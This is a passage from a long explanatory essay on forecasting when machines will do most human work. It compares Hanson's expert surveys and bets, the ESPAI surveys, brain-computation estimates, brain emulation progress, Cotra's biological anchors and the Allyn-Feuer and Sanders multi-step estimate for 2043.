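The first two people gave different answers only because they were asked in different years, and the second and third only because they started at different times. If the field had moved at a constant speed, the second and third would have given the same answer, and the first person's answer would have been only 11 years higher. ESPAI's large gap between veterans and newcomers is therefore evidence against the constant speed that both calculations assume, unless newcomers are misjudging their own era.

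The samples differ in subject as well as experience. Hanson's specialists worked on analogy, knowledge representation, grasping and teaching software. The 2016 ESPAI survey went to authors at two machine learning conferences, who mostly named areas such as deep learning, computer vision and optimisation. People move into areas that are doing well, so a survey of current authors will include many from fields that have recently grown and few from fields that stalled. Hanson's rule of judging a field as people had defined it twenty years earlier was meant to prevent this. ESPAI has no such rule, so its respondents could name an area that hardly existed when Hanson's specialists began their careers.

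The ESPAI projection also covers less than the milestones beside it. Its 19 years are for the median area to reach human level at the tasks that researchers in that area study. Half the areas would take longer, and much paid work isn't a research area at all. In 2016, respondents who named machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years from 2020, while those who named a narrower field implied 44, even though the whole can hardly reach human level before most of its parts do. The broader description led to the earlier date, as it did with "every task" and the job of AI researcher.

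In 2016 the extrapolation and the direct question both gave a median of 40 years until human-level machines. The match wasn't automatic, because respondents didn't have to do the calculation themselves. It is still weak confirmation, since both figures reflect the same people's sense of how close the field is.

The change between survey waves is more informative. The projected wait fell from 40 years in 2016 to 19 in 2023, while at a constant speed it should have fallen by only 7 years, to 33. Some of the extra drop may come from a wider range of venues or younger respondents in 2023, but it fits the respondents' own reports of acceleration.

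The later ESPAI answers deserve more weight than Hanson's in estimating when machines will take over human work. They come from far more people, and they cover the years after the change of pace that his own later respondents noticed. His survey is still a useful reminder that areas outside machine learning may lag, but it doesn't justify a central estimate of several centuries.

Even so, Hanson's range is closer to the surveyed researchers' opinions than the medians suggest. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the aggregate forecast for FAOL gives more than one chance in five to a date after 2417, the far end of Hanson's range, though much of that long tail comes from extending the fitted curves. The aggregate for HLMI, however, gives less than one chance in five to a date of 2217, the near end of his range, or later.

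### What Hanson has said and bet since

Hanson later put even odds on human-level AI by roughly 2150, in a reply written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was asked about a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain, so his estimate does not cover physical work.

Hanson could have given the year 2150 without changing his mind since 2017. He expected then that human-level computers would arrive by about 2117 with emulations, and in two to four centuries, or 2217 at the earliest, without them. A forecaster who is unsure whether emulations will work should have a median between those two dates. Hanson still thought emulation was slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

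Hanson also wrote that he was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not arrive in the next thirty years, and that he'd be happy to bet on it. This conflicts with the surveys more directly than his median does, because ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI slightly better than even odds of arriving by the end of that period.

By then, his main evidence was how the world's income is divided. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been tiny and had risen very slowly, and Hanson advised people to start worrying about displacement once it became large. This share is a sensible measure of adoption but a weaker measure of feasibility, both because adoption takes time and because machines may do the work for much less money. If AI did jobs for a hundredth of the human wage, it could be doing a good deal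 of the work while its share of income still looked small.

Hanson has lost one bet on this subject, a 2020 wager that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020) drew 362 forecasters and resolved against him. A billion dollars is a tiny fraction of the world's wages, so the loss doesn't refute a median of 2150. But it does count against his judgement of how slowly AI's share of the economy would grow, which was a central reason he gave for expecting a late date.

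Hanson has not moved to an early date since. In a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said that bursts of excitement about AI had come roughly every thirty years for more than a century. Each time, some people thought the new technology would soon take over everything, and then the excitement faded. He expects the present burst to fade too, and at least one more to follow.

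He also gave falling birth rates as a new reason for delay. He expects the population and the economy to shrink eventually, which would slow innovation. Present-day civilisation might then decline for centuries before faster-growing groups such as the Amish replaced it. He now fears that the world of emulations he described in *The Age of Em* will come later than he had hoped.

A shrinking population could slow research, but only over generations. If machines can do most human work by the 2040s, the decline will have had little time to slow research by then. Population decline is therefore a reason to push a late forecast later, but not an independent reason to reject an early one.

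Despite his long forecast, Hanson accepted in the same interview that any burst could be the last, and proposed that people set up insurance as soon as possible against robots taking their jobs.

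## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Hanson asked specialists how much progress AI had made and used their answers to estimate how much remained. Other forecasters estimate how much computing power is needed to match the human brain, project how much a given sum will buy in each future year, and choose the first year in which that sum will buy enough. Schmidhuber's answer in the 2017 panel relied on this kind of trend in the price of computing.

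### Why hardware alone does not take centuries

Suppose an affordable computer performs 10^13 operations a second, matching the brain takes 10^16, and computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. The computer is a thousand times too slow. Closing that gap takes three tenfold improvements, or 15 years. In general,

years to wait = 5 × log₁₀(computing needed ÷ computing affordable now)

If matching the brain takes 10^18 operations a second, the shortfall in computing power is a hundred times larger, but the wait grows only from 15 years to 25. A large error in estimating the brain's computing power can therefore change the forecast by only a decade.

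The speed at which prices fall matters more. A tenfold drop every five years means that prices halve about every 18 months. If they halve every two and a half years, as Ajeya Cotra assumed in her 2020 forecast, a thousandfold shortfall takes 25 years to close, which is still far less than centuries. At tenfold every five years, a 200-year wait would require a 10^40-fold shortfall. Someone who expects machines to take centuries must therefore think that prices will stop falling too early, or that something other than hardware is missing. The software may be too hard to write, or the brain too hard to scan or understand.

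Nobody has measured how many operations a second the brain performs, and the answer depends on what the computer has to reproduce. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wanted programs that do the same job as large groups of neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the computing power needed for each neuron when neurons are modelled individually. Multiplying their figures by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives the last three totals below.

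| What the computer reproduces | Operations a second per neuron | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| The work of thousand-neuron groups, Moravec | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Very simple spiking neurons | 4,000 to 40,000 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Neurons with separate ion channels | About 300,000 to over 1 million | 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Mouse neurons with up to five parts, Zanichelli and colleagues | 300,000 to 4 million | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

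These totals are rough, and the middle two leave out the connections between neurons. The lowest and highest differ by a factor of about 3,000, which amounts to 17 years at the assumed pace. The range would be far wider if a faithful copy had to track individual atoms, which Zanichelli and colleagues think is currently unrealistic even for a single neuron.

### From the retina to the whole brain

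Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

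He checked this against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. The comparison is weak support because he had no separate evidence for that fraction.

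The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target. Moravec did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to replace one person when millions of people were available for less. He asked when the hardware would cost about $1,000, and extrapolated from a century of prices to reach an answer of the 2020s. Engineers had predicted the end of such progress in the mid-1970s and again in 1996, but he saw no slowdown in the data.

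In Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he described how his forecast had changed:

| When he made it | Computing needed | Kind of machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project costing a few billion dollars | About ten years away |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 20 years away |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

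The date moved more than four decades later, mostly because he lowered the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000. That cut, by a factor of a few million, adds more than 30 years if computing power per dollar grows tenfold every five years. The hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power adds only ten years.

These dates are for hardware, and Moravec expected the software to follow because he had seen it happen before. For decades AI researchers had worked on computers that ran at about a million instructions a second. When their machines became a hundred times faster in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances and programs learned to read unusual typefaces. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had instead thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons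 and three Einsteins. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also compared estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

By 2015, cheap hardware was clearly not enough. Muehlhauser cited a calculation by AI Impacts that, on Moravec's method, computing equal to a human brain already cost about $3 an hour, less than most wages in rich countries. Yet no machine could do most jobs. Muehlhauser put very little weight on such extrapolations. He pointed out that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and worked with others to build a home. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle.

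### Copying a brain

Brain emulation avoids the software problem by copying a brain that already works. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that divided the work into three steps: scanning the brain's structure, turning the scan into a model and running the model on a computer. Sarma and colleagues attribute to the roadmap an estimate of a roughly 50% chance of emulation by 2064. They add that the date depends on which features of neurons turn out to matter.

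Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field 17 years later. They define an emulation as a system that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation only has to give the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, while an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

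| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Reproduce some basic behaviour |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Correct on 91% of 164 experimental predictions |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 2% of its neurons checked | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons checked | Full-size simulations with estimated wiring |

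The fly result is impressive because the modellers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections. But the tests mainly covered feeding and grooming, and the model left out most of the chemical signals that alter how neurons respond.

Scanning a brain is slow, and checking the scan is expensive. Microscopes photograph slices of brain a few tens of nanometres thick, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a complete mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human checking would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain is more than a thousand times larger. At current speeds, imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the raw data would fill at least an eighth of the world's estimated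 digital storage in 2025. Compression might shrink the data by a factor of 128.

The cost of fully mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. It fell tenfold about every 18 years, much more slowly than the cost of computing. At that pace, it would reach about $1 around 2060. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), from the company that coordinated the report, instead projects a cost near $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion.

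The faster projection is possible if AI takes over the checking. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a system called PATHFINDER that made checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. If this worked across a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion for checking would fall to about $80–250 million, no more than the cost of imaging.

A complete wiring map would still not show how the neurons behave. Researchers study that by recording living brains, and they can record about a million mouse neurons at once. This number has historically doubled about every five years, though optical methods have recently sped it up. At the five-year rate, getting from a million neurons to 86 billion would take 82 years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a complete living human brain will never be possible, because methods that can distinguish single neurons cover only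 tiny parts of it. Modellers would have to work out each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. A problem like this could delay emulation for a very long time, since there is no price trend from which to forecast a solution.

Computing is the most advanced of the three parts. One team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. An hour of simulated brain activity therefore used 0.9 to 1.7 million chip-hours. Assuming a chip-hour costs $1, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 18,000 to 33,000 to match a wage of $50 an hour. If the cost fell tenfold every five years, that would take 21 to 23 years. But the team estimated the wiring from ordinary brain scans, so the simulation was not a copy of anyone's brain and could not have done anyone's job.

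Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons, could shorten the wait for enough computing power to simulate a brain. A single modern graphics chip can do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has less than a third of a terabyte. Memory and communication between chips are now the main limits, and neuromorphic chips typically keep memory close to the processing. Neuromorphic systems on the scale of the human brain existed by 2025, and Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing how well they handle large simulations. Better chips would do little to bring forward a date that depends on scanning and modelling, because they would not supply the missing measurements.

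Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment could speed it up considerably. But the fastest route to a finished brain map depends on AI that can replace skilled human checkers, and probably on AI that can help work out how neurons behave. By the time such AI exists, it may be doing many other jobs, so emulation is unlikely to be the first technology to take over most human work.

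### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much it takes to train one, meaning the whole calculation by which an AI system learns. Training takes vastly more computing than running the system for a moment, which is one reason $3 an hour was not enough in 2015. Forecasts also depend on whose computer the forecaster considers. When Hanson and Moravec (1998) debated the earlier forecast, Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's machine or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. Cotra considered the largest training run anyone would be willing to pay for.

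Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she specified that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She pictured a system able to do almost all the tasks of people who work remotely. The milestone therefore covers less work than HLMI, but it requires people to use the machines on a huge scale.

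Nobody knew how much training such a system would need, so Cotra took several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. For a system about as powerful as the brain, the calculation was roughly

training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

She called the seconds per example the horizon, meaning how long the system must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while running a research project may take months. Making the horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times more computation.

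| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Examples lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
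| Evolution | All the computing done by animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | 10% |

Cotra then projected spending on the largest training runs, the price of computing, and improvements in algorithms that let the same computing achieve more. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are dates by which someone could afford the training, and building the system and putting it to use would take longer.

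In 2020 her own median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she had lowered her threshold to automating most AI research, because she thought automated researchers working at machine speed would soon produce the remaining capabilities. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

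In a later comment, she considered a less demanding milestone than the original and gave it a 25% chance of being reached by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. In the 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI by then was only about 10%.

### What critics of the anchors got right

Many people ridiculed Cotra's anchors, especially the one based on evolution, but the anchors did little harm to the forecast. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result.

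The growth rate was a much bigger problem. Alexander uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, her model had effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency) growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

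Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to the target at about twelve factors of ten. At constant growth,

years to wait = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

This gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth (2042) and just under 12 years at 10.7-fold (2032). Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow. At 3.6-fold growth, a hundredfold error in the training needed moves the date by less than four years, while the error in the growth rate moves it by ten.

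Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. In fact progress was faster at the frontier, where more improvements remained to be found.

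The blogger nostalgebraist argued early on that the elaborate model depended on a few uncertain inputs, chiefly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms was flimsy too. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single numbers for important growth rates. Giving each rate a range would have increased the model's estimated chance of an early date.

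Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method. He saw no reason why a machine should need as much computing as biology had used, and expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. So far most progress has come from larger computers and steady improvements to known methods, as Cotra assumed in her model. Yudkowsky was nevertheless right to expect AI sooner than the model predicted.

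Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but still defended the model. In his Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that if the computing needed becomes affordable this century even on very high estimates, people who put advanced AI centuries away need to explain why that much computing would not be enough. The model is more convincing as an argument against very late dates than as support for 2052. Even for that purpose, it assumes that more computing can eventually make up for missing ideas, and it leaves out wars, regulation and anything else that might halt normal research.

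### Models and judgement side by side

The medians below come from the models and from the surveys by Grace and colleagues. The base-rate model is Tom Davidson's, taken from Epoch AI's review of forecasts, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces.

| Forecast | Method | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Judgement | 2040 |
| Davidson's extension of the anchors, 2023 | Model | 2043 |
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2023 | Survey | 2047 |
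| Biological anchors, 2020 | Model | 2052 |
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2022 | Survey | 2060 |
| Brain emulation, 2008 roadmap | Model of one route | 2064 |
| Davidson's base-rate model, 2021 | Model | After 2100 |
| ESPAI, FAOL, 2023 | Survey | 2116 |

The usual comparison sets the anchors' 2052 and emulation's 2064 against the survey's 2047, which makes the models look more cautious than the researchers. This is partly because Cotra finished her model before ChatGPT, and the 2047 forecast came after it. Earlier waves of the survey had medians of about 2060, about eight years later than the anchors' date. The survey's forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) was later than the anchors' date in every wave.

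The models gave later dates than people who followed AI closely, including Cotra herself by 2022. A person can revise a forecast the same week a surprising product appears, but a model's growth rates stay the same until someone changes them. Cotra's model also treated investment and research progress as fixed trends, although useful AI attracts money and helps researchers work faster. When Davidson added AI's contribution to research, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Crox also used Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030.

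Forecasts for emulation give late dates because emulation is only one way to build a machine that can do human work, while a survey question about machines in general covers every way. Suppose emulation has a 50% chance of arriving by 2064, and other kinds of AI independently have the same chance. The chance that at least one arrives by then is 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), so the median date for the first arrival must be earlier than 2064.

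Base-rate models leave out nearly everything known about the technology. They treat each year of research as an attempt that might have succeeded, and infer the chance of success from the number of failures. In the simplest version, which starts with no opinion about the odds, *n* years of failure give

chance of success within the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. The chance of success reaches 50% after another 65 years, in 2085. Davidson's model starts from lower odds of success in any one year, which puts the median date after 2100. Forecasts from such models do not depend on what the latest systems can do. They are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but a poor final estimate for anyone who has seen those systems work.

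More recent modellers have kept Cotra's projections of effective computing but no longer use the brain to estimate how much is needed. The AI Futures Project bases its estimate of the amount needed for an automated programmer on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete.

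## Multiplying the steps: the case against 2043

Besides affordable computing, machines would need suitable algorithms, robot bodies, enough chips and electricity, and a world stable enough for people to keep building them before they could take over most human work. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance of meeting each requirement by 2043 and multiplied the results to get 0.4%.

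Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They expected enormous progress in AI over the following twenty years, but not enough to meet the contest's definition.

### The bar and the ten steps

The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set the cost limit at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. An AI that outthinks everyone but costs $1,000 an hour would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that excels at some jobs but can't do others. In a comment on the paper, Sanders agreed that AGI of some kind by 2043 was far more likely than transformative AGI.

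Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that can learn nearly any human task | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
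| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps bring the combined probability down to about 1%, and the five disruptions reduce that by roughly three-fifths. The 70% for war implies a 30% chance that war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not a 30% chance of war. AI itself could cause a delay if an expensive, very intelligent system warned people to slow down.

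If the algorithms arrive in 2038, only five years remain to train machines for nearly every job by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that training could go so fast, because simulations are imperfect and feedback from the real world is slow and expensive. Self-driving cars had taken longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic they addressed as Paul replied that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that a company can train tens of thousands of copies of a system at once. Sanders answered that copies help less when each has to wait for the consequences of its actions, and that he struggled to imagine a machine learning to teach swimming by trial and error on children.

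The lowest probability, 16% for running cost, depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing power: 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. That is at least 300 times the highest of the whole-brain totals given earlier. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2.50 an hour, roughly the 2023 price of a leading chip, matching the brain would take 100,000 to a million chips. They would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, 10,000 to 100,000 times too much.

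Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought early AGI might need anywhere from 10^16 to 10^25 operations a second, and did not assume that it must compute as much as a brain. But a commenter who tried the paper's online calculator found that the result depended heavily on the chance of AI needing less than a thousandth of the computation estimated for a brain. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, a system at exactly a thousandth would cost between $2.50 and $25 an hour, and anything much more demanding would exceed the paper's cost limit.

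### How a product goes wrong

The method's great strength is that critics can identify the number they dispute, which Muehlhauser could rarely do with other forecasts. A reader who rejects the brain estimate can replace it, keep everything else and see how the result changes.

The weakness of this method is that multiplying the probabilities of many moderately doubtful steps makes almost anything look improbable. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. The result also changes greatly if a reader is more optimistic about every step. The next table shows the effect of removing a quarter or half of the doubt at each one, so that 60% becomes 70% or 80%.

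| Step | Published | A quarter less doubt | Half the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Learning speed | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Running cost | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| Robots | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 59.5% | 73% |
| Regulation | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Depressions | 95% | 96.25% | 97.5% |
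| **Product** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** | **12%** |

Reducing the doubt at each step by a quarter multiplies the total probability by seven, and reducing it by half multiplies the total by thirty. The running-cost step changes most, but even if it stayed at 16%, halving the doubt at the other nine steps would raise the total to 3.3%.

Multiplying the steps also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster estimates each one separately when they tend to succeed together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI greatly speeds up research, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is about 30% (0.5 × 0.9⁵, plus a negligible amount from the other case). To get the right answer by multiplication, the forecaster has to raise the chance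 of the second step from 50% to 82% to account for success at the first, and adjust each later step in the same way.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They said that their figure for chips would have been much lower than 46% if it had not assumed success at the earlier steps, and that they had raised their estimates of the risk from war and regulation for the same reason. It is hard to check whether they adjusted enough, because nobody has much practice imagining a world in which four remarkable things have already happened.

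### The critics and the replies

In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, several readers criticized the paper as an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages. One of his examples was Nate Silver's low estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which multiplied probabilities for six stages. Another commenter defended the method, pointing out that Yudkowsky had based the supposed fallacy on only two examples, and that businesses routinely multiply probabilities for a series of steps to estimate how many people will become customers, with decent results. But a business has data on each step, and a customer has to pass through all of them, while neither is clearly true of transformative AGI.

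Paul's main objection was that success at one step can make up for failure at another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can work with a clumsier robot. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring every one of them to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. Sanders replied that the paper multiplied conditional probabilities. Paul said the objection still applied, and he was right, because conditioning accounts for steps that tend to succeed together but not for a step that stops being necessary. He conceded that the running-cost step already allowed for algorithms more efficient than the brain.

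Another critic questioned the 30% chance of derailment by war. The critic considered it plausible while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, but argued that this step of the calculation already assumes the world has massively expanded production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "a great criticism" and acknowledged that they might have relied too much on where factories are now.

The same critic noticed that the paper lists events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, such as an international race to build it, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AI or a surge of investment. If each of these three has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI before 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The authors replied that they hadn't explicitly allowed for such events and that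 it was "very reasonable to do so".

Five per cent is probably too high for each event, because most worlds that miss the deadline under the paper's assumptions miss it by decades. But the total of 0.4% is so small that a few overlooked routes with modest chances can easily add up to more. Claiming "under 1%" therefore requires confidence that the list of routes is complete, as well as confidence in the ten numbers.

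### Evidence up to late 2026

The evidence favours a probability above 60% for the algorithms step. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, much faster than Cotra assumed. Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030, but much of that work is done at a computer, so their forecast is weak evidence of whether machines can learn to teach swimming. The step requires machines to learn nearly every task, so it remains some way from certain.

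The evidence on running cost points the same way and matters more. The highest cost in the example above has to fall by a factor of 100,000. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, they fall 256-fold in twenty years, so better algorithms have to cut the cost by a further factor of about 390. If algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, as Cotra assumed, that takes about 23 years, which is too long. At the measured rate of three times a year, it takes less than six. That rate is for training, and the cost of running a system may not fall as quickly, especially when developers let it compute for longer on hard problems. Even so, a probability of 16% looks much too low.

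The jobs AI already does cheaply support this. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $25 buys an hour on ten chips, which together perform 10^16 operations a second. That is a ten-thousandth of the paper's lower figure for the brain. Any job an AI system does within that budget needs far less computing than the brain comparison suggests. One critic made this argument in 2023 about self-driving cars, which ran on about 10^14 operations a second even though driving seems to occupy a good part of the brain. Sanders called the argument excellent but resisted changing his estimate because the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar places.

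The paper's caution is most justified on chip supply, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, while code can spread in a day. Suppose each artificial worker needs ten chips and the aim is to do the work of a billion people. Chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so this would take about 2.4 billion chips. Starting from ten million, the stock would have to double nearly eight times. AI companies have expanded their data centres very quickly since 2023, so eight doublings by 2043 are conceivable, but they would need a great deal of electricity and money. If better algorithms cut the need to one chip per worker, fewer than five doublings would be enough. Progress in lowering running costs therefore also eases the supply problem, and the paper's 46% estimate for this step now looks somewhat low.

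If this evidence justifies 80% for algorithms and 60% each for running cost and chips, the total rises to 2.6%. Raising learning speed to 80% as well, based on Paul's argument about training many copies, doubles it to 5.2%. The estimates for disruptions would need revising too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought wars and depressions could easily delay success past the deadline because it would probably come close to the deadline anyway. If success is likely to come years earlier, a delay is less likely to make it miss the deadline. Raising the combined chance of escaping all five disruptions from 38% to 70% brings the total to nearly 10%. These figures are illustrative, but none is extreme, and together they give a probability 24 times the published one.

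### The paper beside the survey

ESPAI ran in the same year, which makes the comparison unusually direct. HLMI is stricter than transformative AGI because it covers every task rather than nearly all, but more lenient because it only has to be feasible, which doesn't require mass production of robots or chips.

The 2100 figure comes from the paper, and Sanders offered the 2053 figure as a guess made without much thought. The values in the survey columns are approximate because they are linearly interpolated between points on the aggregate curves for 2023.

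| By | Transformative AGI | FAOL | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 0.4% | 14% | 43% |
| 2053 | 3% | 21% | 53% |
| 2100 | 41% | 45% | 75% |

The HLMI question set major disruptions aside, so the fairest comparison for 2043 leaves out the paper's five disruptions. This gives about 1% for the paper and 43% for HLMI. With the disruptions included, the paper's figure is 0.4%, compared with 14% for FAOL. In both comparisons, the surveyed researchers gave full automation by 2043 at least 35 times the paper's probability. By 2100, the paper's figure is close to the one for FAOL. Sanders expects the probability to follow an S-shaped curve, staying very low for the first two decades and climbing steeply later, because extra time helps with factories, training data and recovery from setbacks all at once.

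The aggregate also doesn't show that many researchers were nearly as doubtful as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the median chance given for FAOL by 2043 was 2%.

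## Robots and physical work

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would exist in large numbers by 2043. Such robots may determine when some milestones are reached but hardly matter for others. If software did all office work but no machine could rewire a kitchen, neither HLMI nor FAOL would have been reached. But a system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, even if all plumbers, nurses and furniture movers still had jobs.

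Unlike software, which can be copied, each robot has to be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine robots that can do most manual tasks for a fraction of a worker's cost. Billions of people do physical work, so demand for these robots would be almost unlimited, and the speed of the takeover would depend on how quickly factories could produce them.

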